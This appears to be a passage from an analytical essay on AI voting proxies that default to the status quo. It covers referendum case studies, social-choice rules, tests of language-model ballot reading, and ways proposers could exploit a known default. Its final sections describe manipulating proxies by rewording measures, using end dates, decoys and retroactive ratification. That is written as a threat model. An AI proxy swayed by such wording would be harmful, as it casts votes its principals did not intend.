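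A larger number of proxies would protect the status quo. If a tie counts as a defeat, 60 default votes are enough to defeat the initiative, but it takes 220 to defeat the counterproposal as well. If there are 60 to 219 proxies, their votes only determine which reform takes effect.

Principals may not mind this if the counterproposal is the milder reform. But the same default can also produce the bigger change. If the two texts in the example were swapped, the milder counterproposal would pass by 480 to 420, the initiative would pass by 560 to 340, and the counterproposal would win the tie-break. With the 100 proxies voting, the counterproposal is defeated and the initiative takes effect.

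Voters sometimes accept both texts. In the Bernese Jura, a French-speaking district, both cash proposals won about 65 percent, and the initiative won the tie-break by 8,366 votes to 7,115, according to the canton's official count (Staatskanzlei des Kantons Bern, *Eidgenössische Volksabstimmung 08.03.2026*, 2026). Across the canton, under 5 percent of valid ballots had no answer to the tie-break, so a proxy that always leaves it blank would behave unlike most voters.

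A 2010 Swiss vote offers some evidence of how people vote when they want neither reform. An initiative by the right-wing Swiss People's Party proposed automatically deporting foreigners convicted of certain crimes, while parliament's counterproposal kept case-by-case review. Milic and Vatter's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 28. November 2010* reports a survey of voters taken afterwards. Among those who had wanted both to fail, 97 percent voted against the initiative, but 32 percent voted for the counterproposal, apparently to stop the initiative. On the tie-break question, 74 percent of this group chose the counterproposal, 6 percent chose the initiative and 20 percent left it blank.

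A proxy could follow the 74 percent by voting no twice and then choosing whichever text is closer to its baseline. The tie-break answer counts only if both reforms pass, so it can't weaken the two no votes. On the cash ballot, the closer text was the counterproposal, because it reused the wording of existing law. The evidence for this approach is limited. Only 195 people in the survey fell into this group on the tie-break, and they had a definite preference for the status quo, unlike a principal who has no view.

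Copying the 32 percent is harder to defend, because a tactical yes depends on a forecast. A campaign paper, 2xnein.ch's *2xNEIN zur SVP Ausschaffungsinitiative und Gegenvorschlag*, argued that supporters of reform might split between the two texts and leave both without a majority, in which case it would be absurd for the left to rescue the counterproposal. Instead, the initiative passed with 52.9 percent and the counterproposal failed.

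More tactical votes probably wouldn't have stopped the initiative either. According to the Swiss government's official result (Bundesrat 2011), 50.4 percent of those who answered the tie-break preferred the counterproposal, but the initiative won 15 of the 23 cantonal votes. If both texts had passed, officials would have added each text's percentages of the popular and cantonal tie-break votes, and the initiative would have won by about 115 to 85. Milic and Vatter also think it would have won.

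### Puerto Rico's status votes

Puerto Rico is a US territory that runs its own local affairs, an arrangement known as commonwealth. It has held seven votes on its status since 1967. Only Congress can change the status, so whichever option wins, the commonwealth continues until Congress acts. The reversion therefore doesn't help a proxy choose, and the proxy has to compare the descriptions of the options.

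In Puerto Rico's 1993 status referendum, the commonwealth option won with 48.6 percent, against 46.3 percent for statehood. Each party had written the description of the status it favoured, and the commonwealth party combined the existing status with changes it wanted but Congress hadn't agreed to, such as more federal welfare benefits. Commonwealth was still the obvious choice for a status-quo default, because the only alternatives were statehood and independence.

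The status quo was harder to identify on Puerto Rico's 1998 ballot. A government that favoured statehood described commonwealth as a territory under the authority of Congress. The commonwealth party rejected this description and urged its supporters to choose "none of the above", which won with 50.3 percent. Statehood got 46.5 percent, and the territorial commonwealth option got fewer than 1,000 votes, or 0.06 percent.

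A proxy that compared the descriptions with the law would probably have chosen the territorial option, as those thousand voters did. "None of the above" seems the better choice, because most people who wanted to keep the existing status were using it. The effect of an advisory vote depends on how politicians interpret it, and they were unlikely to judge support for the existing status by the territorial option alone. But "none of the above" could also attract people protesting against the government, so it wasn't purely a vote for the status quo.

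Puerto Rico's 2012 referendum first asked voters whether to keep the existing status, and about 54 percent voted against keeping it. A second question, which everyone could answer regardless of their first vote, offered statehood, independence or a "sovereign free associated state". A voter who defaults to the status quo can answer the first question that way but not the second, because the existing status was not among its options.

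The names on that ballot could also have misled a proxy. The commonwealth's official Spanish name is *Estado Libre Asociado*, and the new option was *Estado Libre Asociado Soberano*. A proxy that searched for the existing name could have voted to end US sovereignty over the island, thinking it was voting for no change.

Puerto Rico's 2024 ballot left out the existing status. The options were statehood, independence, and independence with free association (a negotiated partnership with the United States). Statehood won with nearly 59 percent of the vote.

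Choosing the option closest to the present arrangement doesn't work well here. Statehood would keep the island under US sovereignty, but it would bring full federal income tax and voting members of Congress. Free association might leave more decisions to the island but would make it a separate country. Which is closer depends on what the principal cares about, and the proxy may not know that if the principal has never mentioned the subject.

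### New Zealand's two-stage votes

New Zealand has twice avoided this problem by holding a second vote that included the status quo as an option. In 1992 New Zealanders voted on whether to keep first-past-the-post, the system in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat. Nearly 85 percent voted to change it. On the same ballot, voters chose among four alternatives, and about 70 percent picked mixed-member proportional (MMP), which gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes. In a binding vote in 1993, MMP beat first-past-the-post by 54 to 46 percent.

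Support for change fell from 85 to 54 percent once change meant adopting one particular system. Turnout was much higher in 1993, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, some people who vote for "change" presumably have one alternative in mind and would rather keep the status quo than accept another, which a single vote on whether to change can't show.

New Zealand reversed the order for its flag. In late 2015 voters ranked five new designs, and in March 2016 they chose between the winning design and the existing flag, which won by about 57 to 43 percent. A proxy that defaults to the status quo could not have used its default in 2015, but would have chosen the existing flag in 2016. Leaving that flag off the first ballot did its supporters little harm, because they knew they could vote for it later.

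A proxy could try to help the existing flag by ranking the least popular design highest in the first vote, so that the flag would face a weak alternative. This is risky because, if that design went on to win, the proxy would have used the principal's vote to help bring in a flag that hardly anyone had wanted.

The proxy also needs to check what the status quo is each time a subject comes back. When New Zealanders voted on their electoral system again in 2011, the status quo was MMP, and 58 percent chose to keep it. First-past-the-post was now one of the four alternatives. About a third of voters gave no valid answer to the question about alternatives, so leaving a follow-up question blank was much more common there than on the Swiss tie-break.

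### The proposed three-way vote on Brexit

In July 2018 Justine Greening, a former British cabinet minister, proposed a new referendum on leaving the European Union. Voters would mark their first and second preferences among the prime minister's deal, leaving without a deal and staying. Parliament never called the vote, but a status-quo default would have been hard to apply to it, because staying would have continued the existing membership while leaving without a deal was the legal default.

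Britain had given formal notice in March 2017 that it was leaving the EU. Under the EU treaty, its membership would end two years later unless it withdrew the notice or all the member states agreed to an extension. If the two sides hadn't ratified a deal by then, Britain would leave without one. In early 2019, staying was therefore the status quo under the current-policy baseline, but leaving without a deal was the status quo under the current-law and reversion baselines, because it would happen if the government did nothing.

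The baselines gave opposite first preferences but the same second preference, the deal. The deal kept most EU rules in place for a transition period, so it was closer to membership than leaving without a deal was. It was also closer to leaving without a deal than staying was, since Britain would leave the EU in both cases. A proxy that didn't know which baseline its principal wanted could have ranked the deal second with some confidence, but would have had no basis for choosing which of the other two to rank first.

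### Building the status quo into the voting rule

A different approach is to design the voting rule so that the status quo always has a place in it. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, do this within social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. In the standard model, $n$ voters each rank the alternatives in a set $A$, and a rule turns their rankings into one winner:

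$$f: L(A)^n \to A$$

Here $L(A)$ is the set of all possible rankings. Nothing in this model marks one alternative as the present state, and the present state need not be in $A$ at all. Shapiro and Talmon call the present state Reality, write it as $R$, and add it as an input:

$$f: L(A)^n \times A \to A$$

The same rankings can now produce different winners if the present state $R$ differs. The rankings may also change with $R$. For example, someone might want a new hospital by the river if the town has none, but not think it worth moving an existing hospital there.

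Shapiro and Talmon's main argument is about who controls the list of options. People can keep the present state by voting no on a single proposal, and Shapiro and Talmon see no justification for taking this right away when there are several proposals. If officials ask the public to choose among three new sites for a hospital and don't list its present site, the officials alone have decided that the hospital will move. In their terms, the officials have vetoed the status quo, even though the public appears to be making the decision.

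The argument for listing the status quo is weaker when the status quo can't continue. If a court has struck down a map of voting districts, listing the old map would mislead voters. But this exception applies only when the law has ruled out the status quo, not when officials merely dislike it.

An example that Shapiro and Talmon take from earlier work by Richelson shows how much an omission can matter. Nine people rank three proposals, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the status quo, $s$:

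- three prefer $a$, then $s$, then $b$, then $c$;
- four prefer $c$, then $s$, then $a$, then $b$;
- two prefer $b$, then $s$, then $c$, then $a$.

If each person votes for one proposal and the status quo isn't listed, $c$ wins with four votes. Yet majorities prefer the status quo to $c$ (5 to 4), to $a$ (6 to 3) and to $b$ (7 to 2). Just listing the status quo wouldn't change the result, because it is everybody's second choice and would get no votes.

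Shapiro and Talmon's remedy is to compare each proposal with $R$ and eliminate those that don't beat it:

$$S_R = \{\, s \in A : \text{more voters prefer } s \text{ to } R \text{ than } R \text{ to } s \,\}$$

If no proposal remains, the status quo $R$ stays. If one remaining proposal beats each of the others head to head, it wins. Sometimes none does, because one majority prefers $a$ to $b$, another $b$ to $c$, and a third $c$ to $a$. Under the conservative rule, such a cycle leaves $R$ in place. Other versions choose the proposal that beats $R$ by the most votes, or the one closest to $R$.

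Under the conservative rule, the status quo $R$ wins whenever the proposals form a cycle, even if every voter ranks it last, as Shapiro and Talmon acknowledge. Choosing the proposal with the largest majority over $R$ avoids this outcome and still uses the status quo to break the cycle.

The Swiss ballot already works much like these rules. The first two questions compare each text with the status quo, and the tie-break compares the texts with each other. In the worked example, both texts belong to $S_R$ until the 100 proxies vote, after which only the counterproposal does. So default votes can still replace one reform with another, even under a voting rule designed around the status quo.

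One of Shapiro and Talmon's models of preferences also suggests how a proxy could answer a tie-break. They write voter $v$'s gain from moving from $R$ to $s$ as

$$T_v(R,s) = U_v(s) - U_v(R) - d(R,s)$$

where $U_v$ measures how much the voter values a state and $d$ is the cost of getting there, or the distance. If a proxy has no reason to think that its principal values one state more than another, the two $U_v$ terms cancel and only $-d(R,s)$ is left. The proxy should then rank the status quo first and the other options by their distance from it, which supports choosing the counterproposal on the cash ballot.

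This only works if someone can measure the distance. For budgets, Shapiro and Talmon suggest adding up the money in the items that differ. They offer no such measure for constitutions, so the formula can't settle whether statehood or free association is closer to Puerto Rico's present status.

Later research has used the same idea to protect online votes from fake accounts. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon calculated how large a majority should be required to change the status quo, given the share of fake accounts. They found that genuine voters can still bring about change if up to a third of the accounts are fake. With Reshef Meir, they later studied rules that add virtual votes for the status quo, partly to make up for genuine voters who don't take part.

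Those virtual votes resemble the votes of AI proxies that all default to the status quo. But the rule's designer can set the number of virtual votes to match the expected threat, whereas the number of default votes depends on how many people leave their proxies without instructions.

Someone has to supply $R$ for all these rules, and the model assumes that there is one correct answer. Shapiro and Talmon also assume that a "no" vote keeps the present state, which isn't true of the school sales tax, and that the present state is always available, which isn't true of some votes on school budgets.

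When people disagree about $R$, whoever supplies it may be able to determine the result. Suppose that in early 2019 most British voters preferred staying to the deal, most preferred the deal to leaving without one, and most preferred leaving without one to staying. If officials enter staying as $R$, leaving without a deal wins because it is the only option that beats staying. If they instead enter leaving without a deal as $R$, and voters' rankings stay the same, the deal wins because it is the only option that beats leaving without one.

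## Testing whether a language model reads the ballot correctly

Even where everyone agrees what the status quo is, the language model behind a proxy can misread the ballot. To vote correctly, the model has to know the law in force on the day of the vote, understand negation, work out which legal outcome each answer brings about, and pick the same outcome when someone rewords the question. A wrong vote can come from a failure at any of these, so a builder who scores only the final vote won't know what to fix.

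Most research on AI proxies does not measure whether the model reads the ballot correctly. Gudiño-Rosero, for instance, scores how well digital twins predict their owners' preferences and assumes that the model has understood the proposals. The evidence on the four skills comes mainly from related work on moral dilemmas, legal texts and voting rules.

### Answers that change with the wording

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four language models of the 2024 generation: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems about cooperation. On the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing.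 According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), this held even when acting would have helped more people.

The second study, with 474 new participants, used opposite wordings of the same question, such as whether to allow a practice or whether to forbid it. Someone with a settled view would say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both, so their advice changed with the phrasing, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In an earlier preprint of the paper, GPT-4o was the exception. A third study, with 491 participants, found the same two biases on everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

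Both biases can pass for competence in a status-quo proxy. A model that leans towards "no" or towards inaction will cast the right vote on an ordinary initiative even if it misreads the question, but it will fail on a question like Maine's in 2018, where the status-quo vote was "yes".

Cheung and colleagues also looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developers had trained further as a chatbot showed both biases, but the version without that training didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. If chatbot training is responsible, results from 2024 are a poor guide to newer models, because developers keep changing that training.

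*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) retested the yes/no bias, but not the omission bias, on ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Reversing a question changes more than one thing, so Huang separately varied the answer word, the printed order of the answers, and whether an answer affirmed or denied what the question asked.

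Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning switched off, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the reversal made no difference. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias towards whichever answer came last accounted for −0.21. Switching reasoning on moved the score 0.70 closer to zero. But a model may not reason at all, even at a setting meant to produce some reasoning. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5 percent of calls.

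GPT-5.6-Luna looked much better, scoring −0.08 without reasoning, which is within the margin of error. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a pull of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. A builder who tested the model only by reversing the yes/no question would have missed this bias. Changing the labels can also affect answers by itself. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

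It isn't clear how much of this carries over to ballots. In Huang's data, the pull was largest where a model had little or no preference between answers and disappeared where it strongly favored one. What a "yes" vote does is usually a factual question, so a model that interprets the measure correctly should strongly favor one answer. I expect the bias to matter most on confusing measures, where a proxy most needs to be right.

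### Negation in legal text

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used material closer to a ballot measure. Braun gave five models about 38,000 variations of questions on legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral Small, all released between 2024 and early 2025. One version of a question asked the model to choose between two labels ("Valid" or "Void"), another asked whether it agreed that the clause was valid, and another asked whether it disagreed.

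Putting the English questions in plain yes/no form raised the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

His counts support a different reading of the agree and disagree versions. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one version of each item, so 3,394 English items should produce 3,394 "no" answers. GPT-4o gave 3,453, which is close, but opposite contradictions could cancel out in that total. The other four models gave between 2,374 and 2,712, so they said "yes" to both versions more often than "no" to both. Llama 3.3 70B must have said "yes" to both on at least 1,020 items, or 30 percent.

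So the direction of the bias is doubtful, but the contradictions are real. A proxy with the same fault could classify a "yes" vote as keeping a law under one wording and repealing it under another. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Braun's test on 2026 models. Huang's approve/oppose questions come closest, but they concern moral choices.

### Working out the effect of each answer

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot on real ballot measures. They recruited 1,463 Californians before the November 2024 election and gave about half of them a bot that answered questions using the state's official voter guide. The rest got the guide as a web page. The bot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024.

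One of the three measures was Proposition 33, which would have repealed a state law restricting local rent control. It tests reading well because a "yes" vote would have lifted a state restriction on cities and let them impose new restrictions on rents.

People with the bot did 18 percent better on in-depth questions and answered them 10 percent faster. They were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The bot made no difference to accuracy on basic questions. Its advantage was gone a week later, when people took a similar quiz without either tool. The bot had no clear effect on how they voted.

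These results measure what people learned, not how often the bot confused the effects of "yes" and "no", though frequent reversals would probably have hurt its users' scores. Fulay and colleagues came closer to testing the model directly in their work on delegates and trustees. They paired each policy with a counterpart on which "yes" meant the opposite, such as "Sex education should be mandatory in schools" and a version making it optional or leaving it to parents. But the statements didn't refer to any law in force, so a model could answer both consistently without knowing which one described the status quo.

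### Knowing the present law

The 2026 audits of chatbots tested whether models know current voting procedure, not whether they can read a ballot measure. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models questions about ten states in June 2026, with web search on. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, 6 percent outdated and 6 percent otherwise inaccurate. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and between 61 and 66 percent for Muse Spark, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. One in five of DeepSeek's English answers relied on outdated information.

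Across all six models, 71 percent of answers were accurate and complete in English and 55 percent in Spanish, so a builder whose users read the ballot in Spanish needs to test in Spanish.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports better results. In autumn 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google AI's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of the 402 answers did, though many were incomplete. The results probably differ from the June audit's because States United asked common questions, such as when the primary was, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. A status-quo proxy faces the harder questions about changed or disputed rules, since a measure often reaches the ballot because someone has just changed the law.

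Web search helps chatbots give current answers. Higher Ground Institute (2026) summarises what campaign workers saw in California's June primary. Chatbots picked up news within hours when they searched the web, but when they relied on training data, some discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run without mentioning that he was now running for governor. These observations don't come from a controlled study, but they fit the outdated answers in the June audit.

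### A mirrored test

A builder can test all four skills by writing each measure in two versions, one where "yes" changes the law and one where "yes" keeps it. Both versions must lead to the same pair of legal outcomes. The table shows both versions for an invented city rent cap, once when the cap is in force and once when a petition has suspended it before it took effect. The last column uses current policy as the baseline.

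| State of the law | Question | If "yes" wins | If "no" wins | Status-quo vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in force | Shall the city repeal the rent cap? | No cap | Cap stays | No |
| Cap in force | Shall the rent cap remain in force? | Cap stays | No cap | Yes |
| Cap suspended | Shall the rent cap take effect? | Cap begins | No cap | No |
| Cap suspended | Shall voters reject the rent cap? | No cap | Cap begins | Yes |

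A model that always answers "no" gets half of these right. So does a model that always votes for the cap, because the cap is the status quo in only two of the four rows. To score well, the model has to use both the current law and the wording of the question.

For each row, the builder should first ask the model what the law is today, with a date and a source. The builder should then ask what each ballot answer would do legally and which outcome matches today's law, and ask for the vote last.

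Scoring every answer matters because two mistakes can cancel. In the third row, a model that treats the suspended cap as already in force, and also reverses the effects of "yes" and "no", will choose the correct vote, "no", but as a way to keep a cap that isn't in force.

Let $p_Y$ be the share of votes the model gets right when "yes" keeps the status quo, and $p_N$ the share when "no" does. With equal numbers of each,

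$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{p_Y+p_N}{2}, \qquad \text{pull}=p_Y-p_N$$

A negative pull means the model leans towards "no". For example, a model that gets 82 of 100 "yes" versions and 98 of the 100 matching "no" versions right has an accuracy of 90 percent and a pull of −0.16. On a set of real ballots on which "no" was the status-quo vote nine times out of ten, the same model would score about 96 percent, and its lean towards "no" would be easy to miss.

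The builder should also record the flip rate, the share of mirrored pairs on which the model chooses different legal outcomes. In this example it is at least 16 percent. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that the model reads the ballot correctly, because a model with outdated information may believe that the suspended cap is in force and wrongly vote for the cap under both wordings.

To catch that, the test needs laws that changed after the model's training data ends. Depending on the model, these could include Ohio's ban on replacement levies or the September 2026 ruling on Missouri's map. The builder can test the model on each one without search, with live search, and with the right documents supplied. A model that fails only without the documents lacks information, while one that still fails with them can't read them reliably. Invented laws are also useful because the model can't have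 memorised the answer.

Live search results change from day to day, which makes failures hard to reproduce. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes open-source software that returns the same search results on every run, repeats each question and logs what the model received. Hagar used it to study how stored notes about a user affect answers about the 2026 midterms, in 3,000 trials with six models. With the same questions and search results, adding a note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher appear among the first three cited sources more often, by 33 to 39 percentage points.

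A voting proxy stores this kind of note about its principal, so the builder should repeat the test with a conservative profile, a progressive profile and no profile. The legal effect of a "yes" vote is the same for everyone, so any difference in the answers about legal effects is an error.

Huang's results also suggest repeating the questions with neutral labels and with the answers in the opposite order, and keeping "yes" and "no" away from the model until the end. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used a second model to classify each one. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the responses and never assigned opposite decisions. A proxy could name the legal outcome it chooses, such as "the rent cap stays", and ordinary code could then look up which answer produces it. This keeps the answer words from influencing the choice, but the vote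 will still be wrong if the model has reversed the effects of "yes" and "no".

### How small error rates add up

An accuracy of 95 percent sounds good for a single measure. Over a ballot with 20 measures, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong vote is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

or 64 percent. At 99 percent accuracy it is still 18 percent. For a 95 percent chance of getting the whole ballot right, the proxy needs to be right about 99.7 percent of the time on each measure.

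To be 95 percent confident of such a rate, a builder would need the model to read roughly 1,170 measures without a single error. Rewording the same few measures thousands of times doesn't help much. For this reason, Huang bases the margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas, despite running more than a million trials.

Errors on a real ballot may also cluster. A model that misreads renewals could get every school levy wrong and everything else right. For a given average accuracy, clustering makes a perfect ballot more likely, but the ballots with mistakes contain more of them. A builder should report results separately for repeals, renewals, suspended laws and ballots with several options, since a good average can hide one type that the model nearly always gets wrong.

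Another problem is that proxies running the same model are likely to make the same errors. Suppose 10,000 people use status-quo proxies, each with a 5 percent chance of misreading a measure. If the errors were independent, about 500 votes would be wrong. If all the proxies run the same model on the same text, they will probably all be right, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 10,000 votes are wrong. The expected number of wrong votes is 500 in both cases, but only the shared error could plausibly decide a close local election.

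General chatbots already create some of this risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that voters were using them to research candidates and ballot measures. In a poll cited by the Higher Ground Institute, 15 percent of voters planned to use one to learn about candidates.

Running a second model from another developer would catch some mistakes, because Huang found that biases differ considerably between models. But Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested leaned in the same direction, so two models that agree may both be wrong. Official explanations and sponsors' positions are better checks because they don't depend on another model's reading.

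## How a proposer could exploit a known default

A mirrored test shows how a model handles wording that nobody has tried to make misleading, but people who propose real measures want them to pass. If they know that many proxies vote for the status quo, they have a reason to make a change look like the status quo.

A proposer will probably know the default rule, because principals must be able to read it to knowingly agree to it, and a proposer can read it too. The proposer also writes the measure, may choose the election in which it appears, and decides which options voters get. A proposer with access to the proxies' language model can also redraft a question until the model outputs "yes", which costs almost nothing and is impossible for a campaign to do with human voters.

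Nobody seems to have documented a ballot measure that targets a status-quo default in an AI proxy, which isn't surprising because the existing proxies for public ballots are prototypes that don't cast votes. The evidence comes from ballot wording that misled people, default votes in companies and online organisations, and a few informal tests of AI delegates.

### What the default bloc is worth

Let $d$ be the share of all votes that proxies cast under the same default rule, and call every other vote a direct vote. A measure needs half of all votes, plus one. If the default is against the measure, the whole half has to come from direct votes, so the share of direct votes it needs is

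$$y_{\text{against}}=\frac{0.5}{1-d}$$

If the default is for the measure, the bloc has already supplied $d$, and the share falls to

$$y_{\text{for}}=\frac{0.5-d}{1-d}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the value of moving the bloc from "no" to "yes":

$$y_{\text{against}}-y_{\text{for}}=\frac{d}{1-d}$$

| Default bloc, as a share of all votes | Direct votes needed if the default is against | Direct votes needed if the default is for | Gap |
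|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 11.1 points |
| 20% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25.0 points |

When proxies that default to the status quo cast 10 percent of the votes, a measure backed by 45 percent of direct voters loses if the proxies recognise it as a change and wins if they mistake it for the status quo. The mistake lowers the direct support the measure needs by the same number of percentage points whether the threshold is half or 60 percent, because the threshold cancels out of the difference.

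These calculations assume that people who leave a question to their proxies would otherwise have skipped it or voted in the same proportions as everyone else.

The gap also depends on turnout, because it equals the number of default votes divided by the number of direct votes. Suppose 120,000 Missourians had proxies that voted in every election. About 1.2 million people voted in the August 2026 primary, so the proxies would have been worth 10 points there. KCUR's *Missouri voters gave 2 big wins to direct democracy* (2026) reports that a measure called Amendment 6 passed in November by 60 to 40 percent, a margin of about 415,000 votes. That implies about 2.1 million votes in all, so the same proxies would have been worth less than 6 points.

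A proposer who wants the bloc's help would therefore prefer a quiet election, and Missouri's governor can choose one. *Governor Kehoe Places Four Constitutional Amendments on August Primary Election Ballot* (Missouri Governor's Office, 2026) says he chose the date to prepare for each outcome and let voters consider each issue carefully. AI proxies were not a factor in his decision, but they might be in a future governor's.

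Missouri voters rejected a new congressional map by 62 to 38 percent, so another 24 "yes" votes for every 100 cast would have produced a tie. Proxies that treated the new map as the status quo, as a current-policy proxy could have done in August, would have reversed the result if they had cast slightly more than 24 out of every 124 votes, or about 19.4 percent. That would have taken about 500,000 proxies in addition to the roughly 2.1 million people who voted.

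A much smaller bloc can decide a closer vote. Missouri's 2024 amendment on abortion rights passed with 51.6 percent of the vote, according to KBIA's *Missourians reject Amendment 3, keeping abortion legal in the state* (2026). A bloc voting "no" by default would have defeated it if it had cast about 3.1 percent of all votes.

### Five moves and the baselines they defeat

| Move | Baselines it can defeat | Baselines that resist it |
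|---|---|---|
| Calling a change "keep" or "restore" | All three, if the proxy relies on the ballot wording | All three, if the proxy works from the law itself |
| Giving a new law an end date, then asking voters to renew it | Current policy | Current law and reversion |
| Acting first and asking for approval afterwards | Current policy | Current law, if the act had no legal force; reversion, if a "no" would undo the act |
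| Listing existing law beside the real change | Current policy and current law, if the proxy thinks a "no" would remove the existing law | Reversion |
| Leaving the status quo off the ballot | All three | None |

A proxy that reads the printed question last has some protection against the words "keep" and "restore". "Restore" is harder to handle because it can be accurate. If the proxy uses an earlier baseline date or a look-back period, it may still count a law that disappeared a year ago as current. The Missouri Catholic Conference's *HJR 73 Will Appear on the 2026 Ballot as Amendment 3* (2025) said the amendment would "restore health and safety standards for abortion clinics", and a proxy with a long enough look-back would have had some reason to agree.

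A proposer can exploit the default by giving a new tax an end date. With a 10 percent bloc against it, a permanent new tax needs 55.6 percent of direct votes. A five-year tax needs the same share, but voters are probably more willing to support it. Once people are paying the tax, a current-policy proxy votes to renew it, so the renewal needs only 44.4 percent. If the legislature can pass the temporary version without a public vote, the tax never needs to win 55.6 percent.

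Official wording can help with the second step. In August 2026 Missourians voted on a small sales tax for parks and soil conservation, which they vote on every ten years. Christian County's *Fair Ballot Language* stated that a "yes" would "continue" the tax and that the measure "will not increase or decrease taxes". That is right compared with current policy, but not compared with current law, under which the tax would end. The end date seems to be there for ordinary review, but a proposer could copy the arrangement.

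Legislators can also use an end date to get rid of a programme. If they make it expire unless voters renew it, proxies that use current law or reversion to identify the status quo will vote to let it expire.

A proposer could act before the vote. In Missouri, officials held a primary using the new map before the public had voted on the map. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum whose token holders vote on its affairs, is a clearer case. In March 2023 the foundation that supports the network asked token holders to approve a package of governance rules, which included giving the foundation 750 million tokens, then worth close to $1 billion. As votes came in against the package, the foundation said it was seeking "ratification" of decisions it had already made. It had by then sold some of the tokens and lent others. Holders rejected the package, and the foundation split it into separate proposals.

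A current-policy proxy would have voted "yes" to that package, because the foundation already had the tokens and was spending them. It would have voted "no" to a later proposal that the foundation return most of them. That proposal also failed, without votes from proxies. A proxy using the reversion baseline would have voted "no" to the original package, but it isn't clear what a "no" was supposed to undo.

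A proposer could make "yes" look like the status quo by listing existing law beside the change. Suppose four of a measure's five provisions repeat the law in force. "Yes" matches present law on those four, while "no" matches it on all five, since the existing law stays either way. But if a proxy assumes that rejecting the measure would remove all the provisions listed, "yes" will look much closer to the status quo. A proxy that knows nothing about current law is safer here, because all five provisions look new to it and it votes "no".

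If a proxy votes for the option nearest the status quo, a proposer can easily manipulate its vote by leaving the status quo off the ballot and adding a more extreme decoy. Suppose a parking permit costs $10. Officials who want to charge $15 can offer $15 or $40, and officials who want to charge $40 can offer $40 or $100. In both cases, the proxy votes for the price the officials want.

### Missouri's Amendments 3 and 4

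Missouri courts have dealt with two recent ballot summaries that presented existing law as new. The wording could mislead people, but it wouldn't necessarily have misled a status-quo proxy.

Missouri's Amendment 3 would have repealed the abortion rights that voters approved in 2024 and banned most abortions. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Anna Fitz-James v. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, et al* (2025) reproduces every version of the ballot summary. The legislature's original had six points, none of which mentioned the repeal. One was that the amendment would "allow abortions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies, rape, and incest". The state constitution already protected abortion in all those cases up to fetal viability, the point at which a fetus is likely to survive outside the womb.

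The secretary of state also had to explain what a "no" vote meant, and wrote that it "will not amend the Missouri Constitution to allow abortion" in those cases. This was literally true, but a reader could easily conclude that a "no" vote would leave abortion illegal even after a rape.

Someone who supported those exceptions might have voted "yes" to get them. A status-quo proxy that made the same mistake would have read the measure as a proposal to allow something new and voted "no", the correct status-quo vote, for the wrong reason. A proposer writing for such proxies would do the reverse of what Missouri's legislators did and present new restrictions as existing law.

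A trial judge sent the summary back twice, then accepted a version whose fourth point began "Repeal Article I, section 36, approved in 2024". In December 2025 the appeals court decided that voters wouldn't know what section 36 was. It put the repeal first, described the rights in plain words and added the twelve-week limit on abortions after rape or incest. Most voters had no use for the citation, but a proxy could have looked it up, and might have found it more useful than anything else in the old summary.

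The amendment also covered gender-transition treatment for minors, which Missouri banned in 2023. The ban on surgery is permanent, but KBIA reports that the ban on puberty blockers and hormones expires in August 2027. Amendment 3 would have put both bans into the constitution with no end date.

With this combination, a current-policy proxy has to vote "no" to keep abortion law as it is, but "yes" to keep the ban on hormones past next August. If the status quo is instead defined as current law or reversion, both parts are reasons to vote "no". A proposer who wanted current-policy proxies to support a repeal could attach extensions of several expiring rules to it, until a "yes" vote preserved more of the present arrangements than it ended.

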